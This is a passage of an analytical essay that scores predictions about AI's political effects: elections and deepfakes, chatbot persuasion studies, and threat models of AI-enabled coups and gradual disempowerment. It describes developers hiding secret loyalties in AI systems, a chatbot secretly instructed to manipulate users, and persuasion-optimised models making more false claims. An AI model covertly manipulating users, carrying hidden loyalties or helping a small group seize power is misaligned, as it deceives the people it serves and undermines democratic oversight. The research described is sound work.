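The forecaster who predicts continuity scores best on nine movements and is badly wrong on the tenth. The penalty for that miss is small enough to overlook under the Brier score but hard to miss under the logarithmic score, which Tetlock and colleagues recommend when the aim is to avoid missing catastrophes.

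In 1997, specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, and other forecasters put it at 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. A good record in quiet times is not strong evidence that a forecaster would predict an upheaval.

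"Politics will go on much as before" is also a good prediction for the next election but a poor one for the next hundred years, because the chance of an upheaval grows with time. If that chance is 1% in any year, the chance of at least one upheaval in *T* years is 1 − 0.99^*T*, which is about 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Many of Tetlock's forecasters raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer.

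### Forecasting by machine, a few months ahead

AI systems have recently become very good at short-term forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with one made up of the ten best AI programs. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Humans still took the top four individual places.

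Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI programs with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several systems were statistically level with them by July. The institute had last questioned the superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who now works with a company that makes such a program, drops his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on political questions. He changed his mind partly because AI programs held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament.

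These tests cover very short periods. The questions in the spring 2026 contest had answers by May, and Metaculus (2026) gives as typical examples how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. A question about what a new medium will do to parliaments by 2050 covers a period about fifty times longer, and there are no similar cases to count. Old predictions can't be used to test AI models over longer periods, because the models' training data already contain the history of technologies such as the telegraph.

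Predicting a technology's effects also involves a different form of question, because it requires comparing what would happen with the technology and without it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI programs did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this party wins, how likely is a stock market crash?") than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the programs had improved but were still behind superforecasters.

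Causal questions are even harder, because a bad economy might cause the party's victory rather than follow from it, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the other party had won. The institute is trying to avoid these problems by using the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, then compare a program's causal forecast with the change's actual effect.

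Forecasts about AI itself have been unusually poor. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. His example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous unsolved math problems, by the end of that year.

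## AI predictions that can already be checked: elections and persuasion, 2023 to 2026

Forecasters have kept underestimating how fast AI improves, but in 2023 and early 2024 many people overestimated how much it would affect the next few elections. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made fluent writing almost free. Other programs could make deepfakes, such as a clone of a politician's voice or a video of a speech that never took place. Days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, someone released a fake recording in which a liberal party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, but it gave people who feared deepfakes a case to cite.

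### What people expected

The best-known warning came from the World Economic Forum (2024), which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders. Its report ranked false information as the most severe global risk over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. The Forum argued that AI could help bad actors flood the world with false stories just as more than 3 billion people were due to vote. The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. Carolina Klint, whose consultancy helped produce the report, told CNBC Africa that AI offered a new way to sway very large numbers of voters.

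Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that one of his greatest concerns was a model's ability to persuade people through "one-on-one interactive disinformation". In February 2024 Britain's home secretary, James Cleverly, warned that people working for hostile states might use deepfakes to hijack the general election.

Most of these warnings relied on the same reasoning: AI makes convincing fakes cheap to produce, so there will be more of them, so more people will see and believe them, so votes will change.

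*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) disputed nearly every step in the argument that generative AI would make misinformation much worse. False stories were already plentiful and free, they argued, and most people saw very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions read most of them, and could already find as many as they wanted. Better-looking fakes would therefore go mostly unseen. They also argued that reliable news is so much more common than misleading news that AI would have to increase the appeal of falsehood 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of truth for the net effect to favor falsehood. They expected modest effects at best, though they acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies. In a footnote, they set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots might befriend people on a large scale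 and then mislead them.

### What happened in 2024

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, checks the warnings against every case that *Wired* recorded in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

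Crude edits were much more common than AI-made material. The News Literacy Project, which collected false claims about the American election, found them seven times as often. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his rival's victory.

The most notorious deepfake of 2024 was a robocall in which Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, it took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and nobody repeated it. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine. In Europe, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified only 27 AI-made items that went viral around that year's elections. Vice reports that they mostly reached people who already agreed with them.

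These counts are imperfect evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan, who judged each faker's intent, had predicted in 2023 that AI would cause no "misinformation apocalypse". Lists of known fakes omit whatever circulated in private chat groups, and they don't measure how many votes the fakes changed.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 with about 23%. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, citing undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign. However, the intelligence documents that the president had declassified mostly described older methods. About 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active two weeks before the vote, and someone had paid influencers to promote Georgescu, who had declared no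 campaign spending. TikTok does use AI to choose which videos people see, so the judges had reason to mention it, but the fake recordings and AI-written arguments that forecasters had feared played little part in the case against him. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the rerun in May 2025.

### From Buenos Aires to Texas

The fakes of 2025 were better timed. On the eve of the Buenos Aires city election in May, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's leading candidate had withdrawn. The party came third in a city it had governed since 2007, though it was already struggling in the polls. In October, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she won with 63% of the vote.

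The American midterms of November 2026 were a much larger test, because campaigns now bought AI advertisements openly. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 of them, worth more than $137 million. The total for the 2024 cycle was $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Spending was also rising quickly. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) had appeared earlier the same month. Still, $137 million is a little over 1% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for the whole cycle.

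Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that Republican campaigns made the vast majority of these ads and used them to show Democratic opponents in invented scenes. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Dale Leal (2026) points out in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rule covered such ads, and many did not disclose the use of AI.

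James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the main targets. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes AI advertisements that distorted his words and positions. He won. After the election, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Talarico's victory is only weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because Republicans lost up and down the ballot and the result can't show whether an advertisement gained its sponsor half a point or nothing.

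Foreign governments' campaigns also used AI. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Russian and Iranian operations that relied on ChatGPT. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, with local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials, while the Iranians' AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

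ChatGPT saved both groups the cost of writers, but to reach readers they still needed either editors who would accept an article or an institute that looked real. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in 2023 that distributing false stories was the hard part and that AI did not make it cheaper.

### How well chatbots persuade

Unlike a fake video, a chatbot can answer people's objections. This kind of persuasion was closer to Altman's worry, and by 2025 researchers were testing it on a large scale.

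*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the biggest test, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. About 40% of the effect remained a month later. Microtargeting, or tailoring the argument to the individual, again helped little, adding less than half a point.

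*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested AI models that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a real campaign might get different results.

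*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it can produce. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made it write short replies at human speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

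When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The fact-heavy approach that changed opinions the most produced the fewest signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed. This suggests AI is more useful to parties for getting supporters to act than for converting opponents.

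The most persuasive models were also less accurate. In the 2025 British experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to argue from information. The researchers estimated that a model built for maximum persuasion would get about 30% of its claims wrong, compared with 16% for the average model.

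The models' persuasiveness depended on the number of claims they made, and a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. But the errors themselves did not seem to persuade people, since one model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make facts up. In the experiment with the debaters, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

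### Why both results can be true

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use with a single openly persuasive conversation. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, it argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot and had the openly persuasive conversation at the end.

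| | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Shift in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point, not distinguishable from zero |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The gap is about tenfold, and limited reach accounts for a factor of about two. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by only 51 percentage points, even though the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for the people the arguments reached. The remaining factor of five arises because a passing remark in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than ten minutes of argument. Some of the effect had probably also worn off before the final survey.

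Suppose a state has 2 million voters, and a party's chatbot shifts the opinions of anyone who talks to it by 10 points in the party's favor, of which 4 remain on election day. Assume, generously, that these points turn directly into votes. If 1% of voters talk to the chatbot, the party gains 20,000 × 0.04 = 800 votes. If 20% do, it gains 16,000, which could decide a close race. If the other party has an equally persuasive chatbot, the gains mostly cancel out.

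The effect of such conversations depends largely on how many people have them, and at present that number seems small. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with its model Claude in late September 2026. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. These shares may understate the reach. If a voter uses a chatbot two hundred times in a season and asks about the ballot once, only 0.5% of their conversations concern the election, but that one answer could still decide their vote. In a survey reported by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. People who ask about a local judge or an obscure ballot measure often have no firm opinion, so they should be easier to persuade than partisans, whom campaigns usually fail to convert.

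The gap between experimental and real-world effects would narrow if more people asked chatbots how to vote, or if chatbots started the conversations themselves, for instance on messaging apps. A company could also make its chatbot push users harder, but this would hurt the company, because Velez and colleagues found that even their restrained version made users rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending. Investigators could also catch the company by asking the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. The fading of persuasive effects matters less when the conversation takes place the day before the vote.

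Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that chatbots can persuade but expects them to have little effect on election results. He is more worried that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news media will wear down trust in them.

### How the predictions score

The World Economic Forum experts' prediction is marked as failed, the first warning in these tables to fail, although a scorer who gave more weight to the Romanian ruling might say "partly held up". The method used here does not score warnings that people acted on, and people did act on the warnings about 2024. That February, American regulators ruled that existing law banned robocalls with AI-generated voices, and twenty technology companies promised to fight deceptive election content. But the 2026 campaign makes it less likely that these measures explain the failure. There was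 no federal rule on AI advertisements, campaigns bought hundreds of them, and chatbots still produced realistic pictures of ballot stuffing when researchers asked, according to Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). There was still no sign that fakes had decided an important race.

The failed warnings repeat the mistake that Briggs and Maverick made about the telegraph. This time the wrong assumptions were about people, who see little political material and mostly believe what suits their side. The hopes and fears about the internet failed for the same reason. The persuasion experiments could lead to an error similar to generalising from early users, because they paid participants to discuss politics for nine minutes and don't show how many people would do it unpaid.

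The sceptics did well, but predictions that little will change usually succeed over short periods. Their reasoning also looks weaker than their conclusion in one respect, because Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned persuasive chatbots only in a footnote, and these are now the strongest part of the case against the sceptics. The sceptics' success covers only the fears of 2023 about elections that have since taken place. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) passed on a warning about the midterms that cannot be judged yet, because nobody has measured the advertisements' effects.

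| Prediction | Level of claim | Way of reasoning | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023: models will be able to persuade and mislead voters one to one | 2, political practice | Argument from properties | Partly held up |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023: cheap AI text will not bring a wave of effective misinformation, because reaching people stays expensive | 2, political practice | Incentive analysis | Held up |
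| Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023: AI will have modest effects at best on misinformation | 2, political practice | Continuity prediction | Held up |
| World Economic Forum's experts, 2024: AI-driven false information will seriously disrupt elections within two years | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Expert survey | Failed |
| The Fulcrum, 2026: AI disinformation will be among the biggest threats to the midterms | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Argument from properties | Cannot be scored |

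## AI predictions that are still open: government and political power

The failed warnings about AI and elections had deadlines of a year or two. Predictions about who will hold power once AI can do much of a government's work are mostly about events decades away, and all of them would be marked "cannot be scored" today. But they rely on kinds of reasoning that people have used in earlier predictions, and the record of those predictions can help a reader judge how far to trust each one.

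### Dictators, democracies and data

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known prediction that AI will help dictators. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), he described democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing information. A dictatorship gathers information and decisions in one place, and in the twentieth century nobody could process all of it fast enough, which he gives as one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. But machine learning works better with more data, so a state that put a billion people's records in one database would get better algorithms than one that respected privacy. He concluded that the old handicap of dictatorships "may become their decisive advantage".

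This is an argument from properties at level 4 (type of government, war and peace). Cantril and Allport argued the same way about radio in 1935, but they expected radio to favour democracy. Harari wrote "may" or "might" at nearly every step and gave few dates.

Two steps in Harari's argument look weaker now than in 2018. The language models behind most of the progress since then learned largely from text on the open internet, which no dictatorship has to itself. He also assumed that AI would "probably always obey its human masters", but at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he said nearly the opposite. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* quotes him calling AI an agent, not a tool, and comparing it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. If that is right, AI could become a rival to a dictator who lets it make decisions.

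Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the opposite outcome in 2024. He thought a coalition of democracies could turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a 2026 critique, objects to the word "eternal", pointing out that Amodei spends pages on how fragile democracy is and then treats its victory as permanent. It also points out that he leaves out competitors, revenue and investors, although his company sells AI. Amodei did write that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. His prediction depends on what democracies do, so it is easier to defend than Reagan's claim about the microchip but also harder to prove wrong.

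### States under strain

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worries more about governments becoming too weak. In the think tank's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could stop caring about privacy, line their homes with an impenetrable material, or ban the glasses and create a powerful inspectorate. He argues that AI resembles the glasses because it extracts information from signals that used to be harmless. For example, it can work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

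Hammond expects AI to be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press", and his main historical case is the English Civil War. This is argument by analogy at level 4, and it gets an important date wrong. He writes that Parliament's controls over the press all but collapsed in 1643, but they had collapsed in 1641, and Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. So a government that felt threatened by print was trying to control it again within two years.

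Hammond did, however, write down dates, which few people who argue from the printing press have done. The third *AI and Leviathan* essay sets out what he expects if the American government hardly changes:

- By 2027 most content on the internet is synthetic.
- By 2029 it is possible to build AI that is indistinguishable from people on most tasks.
- From 2032 to 2035, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts and AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit.
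- After 2040 the United States would be a failed state but for scattered, mostly private, enclaves.

He expects this to happen as people switch to private services. After ride-sharing apps arrived in New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years, and the app companies' rules largely replaced those of a public commission.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as skilled people on most mental tasks, could threaten liberty in two ways. It could make the state all-seeing, and it could also give companies, gangs and individuals powers that the state cannot match. The paper borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and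 roughly balanced.

A prediction that countries may leave the corridor on either side can hardly be proved wrong unless somebody measures the corridor. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by having language models score the power of state and society over time. Colombia ends with about 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo with about 3.2 for each. The scores mostly agree with Acemoglu and Robinson's own classification, but this is weak confirmation because the models probably learned about their book in training.

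Bullock and colleagues make a more specific level 1 claim about the cost of monitoring. Police usually look through camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but AI could watch every camera all the time. They worry that this would lead to "perfect enforcement" of laws that work only because officers overlook small offences. In 2022 the American road safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same, but every instance was visible when the software did it.

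Language models could make it much cheaper to monitor what a population says and writes. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff, and nearly twice that many informants, for 16 million people. As a rough estimate, if each citizen spoke and wrote 10,000 words a day, reading all 160 billion words would take more than 1.3 million people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. At an assumed price of 15 cents per million words, a small language model could do it for $24,000 a day.

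Handling the program's errors would take more resources than the reading itself. If the program wrongly flagged one citizen in a thousand each day, officers would have to deal with 16,000 false suspects daily. Harari describes how Israeli forces arrested a Palestinian labourer in 2017 because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as "hurt them".

Some evidence from China suggests that monitoring also protects governments. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) matched local police purchases of facial-recognition technology with reports of unrest and found that police bought more after unrest. Fine weather usually brings out more protesters, but this effect was smaller in places where police had already bought more of the technology.

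### Governments that need fewer people

The outcome of several uprisings described earlier depended on whether soldiers would obey, and Bangladesh's government fell when they stopped. Many soldiers also held back in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours of the declaration, the members who had got inside voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

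Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three routes:

1. A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
2. Developers hide a secret loyalty in AI systems that others, including the armed forces, later rely on.
3. A few people get sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

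This is a level 4 claim. It is mostly an analysis of incentives, based on who would control the AI systems and what they could gain, but it assumes that these systems will be able to do the work of soldiers and officials.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They give two reasons why states serve their citizens at all. People can vote, and states need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The second reason, they argue, may matter more than the first. Their argument about states then goes roughly as follows:

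1. AI does more of the work, so governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages.
2. AI also takes over policing, defence and administration, because it is cheaper, does not challenge authority, and rival states are using it.
3. A government that ignores its citizens now loses less by doing so.
4. Companies that profit from automation use their wealth to influence laws and opinion, which makes the change harder to stop.
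5. Elections continue, but they decide less and less.

They think that, in the worst case, people could lose the means to feed themselves. This too is incentive analysis at level 4. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho examines a similar danger, but he calls it a tail risk and allows that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two such scenarios and identifies an assumption that gradual accounts share, which is that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption matters because a long pause at any step would give voters and legislatures time to respond.

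### Slow adoption and better debate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubted the early warnings about AI and elections, also doubt that government will change quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that it affects society when people use it rather than when it is developed. Before a new ability can change a ministry, someone has to build a product, train staff, reorganise offices and often amend laws. A better model does not remove most of these delays. This is a continuity prediction, mainly at level 2 (political practice), though they expect large changes over decades.

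*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) predicted that the world of 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". It also repeated a bolder claim, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That claim has held so far, but it looks much less safe now that the best AI programs roughly match professional forecasters.

Governments have adopted AI quickly by their own standards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, counted 571 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. But a count of uses does not show that anything changed. Bullock and colleagues describe a test in which a program picked out fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. The tax department was still slow to act, because it had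 no procedure for following up the program's findings.

Others hope that AI will improve democracy. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on this. In one, a language model suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and the conversations improved. In another, a model wrote statements that groups with mixed opinions preferred to those written by people. In a later British study, Tessler and colleagues (2024) found that participants chose the AI's statement over a human mediator's 56% of the time.

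Summerfield and colleagues also mention a more radical possibility, in which AI agents that model each citizen's beliefs could hold an "election" on every decision. Toffler's and Grossman's similar predictions about cable boxes and keypads failed. AI agents would remove one reason for those failures, because citizens would no longer have to cast each vote themselves. Another reason would remain, since officials would still have to give up power. Summerfield and colleagues present the idea as an opportunity rather than a forecast, and they also describe risks, such as officials blaming a machine for their own decisions.

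In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), 73% thought that rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. In a Pew survey published in 2025, only 11% of AI experts and 9% of the public expected AI to have a good effect on American elections over the next 20 years. Both surveys measure attitudes, not the probability that a particular government will change, and technical experts have had no better record than others on questions of this kind.

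### AI as a worker

The predictions scored in earlier sections are all about technologies that carry messages between people. A chatbot that argues with voters is similar enough for the comparison to be useful. But an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, can also do an official's job. It might decide a claim for benefits, choose whom the police question or steer an armed drone. The main objection to using the history of media to judge predictions about AI is that media such as television did none of these things.

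The objection is strongest where earlier predictions failed because of how audiences behave, as the warnings about deepfakes did. A program that lists people to arrest doesn't have to convince an audience. The record also can't show what happens when police and soldiers are machines, since every government in it employed people, and its reassuring cases, such as Bangladesh and South Korea, depended on people refusing orders.

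The telegraph and the telephone both moved decisions from the person on the spot to someone at the centre, which Bullock and colleagues fear AI will also do. AI would go further by removing the person on the spot altogether.

Other lessons apply whether a technology carries messages or does work. People who predicted a type of government from a technical feature usually left out how governments and companies would respond, and Harari's argument also leaves this out. Asking who will own and control the technology also seems at least as useful for AI as it was for radio, because training the strongest models takes huge amounts of money and computing power.

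A dispute in 2026 shows why it matters who owns AI systems. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the freedom to use it for any lawful purpose and declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. For a while, the company's refusal constrained the government somewhat as soldiers can constrain a coup by refusing to take part. But a company's refusal is a weaker protection, because a government can change suppliers more easily than it can find another army.

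The record also suggests that technical forecasts will do better than political ones. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded the point about society. The pooled tables show the same gap between level 1 and level 4.

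But gradual progress so far does not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the website LessWrong, makes this point against Narayanan and Kapoor. It is a good objection, because a change can be slow for ten years and still lead to something new.

### Oil, armies and factories

If AI replaces workers, the most useful comparisons may be with other things that changed how much rulers needed their people. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of oil. A government funded by oil needs little tax and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

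Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that becoming dependent on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the effect began in the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy would depend largely on whether its profits go straight to the state or to companies that the state must tax. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

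*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* draws a comparison with weapons, noting that after the Roman Republic, democracies spent about three-tenths of recorded history as local governments or minor powers. The usual explanation for their later success is that rulers who needed millions of riflemen had to offer them something in return, such as the vote. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014) found that railways made mass armies possible and that precision weapons later made them less useful. Yet voting rights have mostly survived the end of conscription, and the Soviet Union had an enormous conscript army without democracy. People may therefore win rights partly because rulers need them as soldiers, and keep those rights after the need ends.

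A similar argument applies to factories as to armies. Bullock and colleagues cite Sam van Noort's finding that a larger share of workers in manufacturing makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which makes democracy more likely. Automation could weaken this pressure for democracy by reducing that share.

In a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares the pace of change from AI to the electrification of factories. Electric motors took about four decades to transform American industry because owners gained little until they had rebuilt their plants around the motors. An AI agent that uses the same screens and forms as a clerk may require less rebuilding.

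None of these comparisons has a long list of scored predictions like the one for media. They show that the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* is plausible, but not how often such predictions come true.

### How much confidence each claim deserves

The table ranks the open claims by how much confidence the record justifies, which is not the same as how much they matter.

| Claim | Level | Way of reasoning | Confidence | What would change it |
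|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and paperwork will get much cheaper, and governments will do more of both | 1 and 2 | Trend extrapolation, incentive analysis | High | Published counts of government AI uses fall for several years |
| Government will look much the same in 2027 as in 2025 (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 2 | Continuity prediction | High for 2027, falling quickly after | A large democracy lets AI decide tax or asylum cases with no official responsible |
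| Authoritarian governments will use AI to tighten control | 4 | Incentive analysis | Medium | Mass protest topples a ruler who has advanced AI surveillance and a loyal army |
| AI-assisted debate will give citizens more say between elections (Summerfield and colleagues' hope) | 3 | Argument from properties | Low to medium | A national parliament binds itself by law to act on the results |
| Citizens will slowly lose influence as states need them less (Kulveit and colleagues) | 4 | Incentive analysis | Medium on direction, none on size | Taxes on wages shrink for a decade and voters' rights do not |
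| AI will let a small group seize power (Davidson and colleagues) | 4 | Incentive analysis | The record cannot say | An army puts armed AI systems under one person's sole command |
| AI will be at least as destabilising as printing (Hammond) | 4 | Argument by analogy | Low | Courts or tax offices in several rich countries stop functioning by 2035 |
| AI by its nature favours dictatorship (Harari) | 4 | Argument from properties | Very low | Dictatorships overtake democracies in income per person because of central planning by AI |

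The prediction that monitoring will become cheaper comes first because it would continue a measured trend and serve people who already want to monitor. The best evidence against it is the tax department that ignored its fraud program, since an office can buy software without changing what it does.

Predictions that little will change are usually right over a year or two, and the claim about 2027 covers no more than that. Change could come sooner if Hammond is right that general AI systems will learn jobs by watching people do them, which would remove much of the work of fitting new software into an office.

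Kalathil and Boas were right that authoritarian governments could keep control of the internet, and the Chinese evidence on facial recognition suggests that AI also helps them keep control. This evidence does not establish Harari's stronger claim about dictatorships outperforming democracies. A dictator's AI may still mislead him, because a model trained on censored text and frightened officials' reports will repeat their errors, and processing false information centrally does not correct it.

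Some experiments support the hope that AI will improve political debate. However, Arterton found in the 1980s that electronic projects mattered only when they were linked to officials who were about to make a decision. Cheap AI mediators remove a cost that limited those projects, but they do not give officials a reason to listen.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is the hardest case to place. The pooled tables include two level 4 predictions that came from incentive analysis alone. Both were right about the direction of change, but two cases are weak evidence, and neither involved a state that could do without its people. One objection to the paper's prediction is that voters would still have their votes while they were losing their jobs, and could use them to tax the owners of AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those owners would be using their wealth to influence the same elections. The outcome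 depends mainly on whether voters act before they lose their bargaining power, and no earlier technology tested that.

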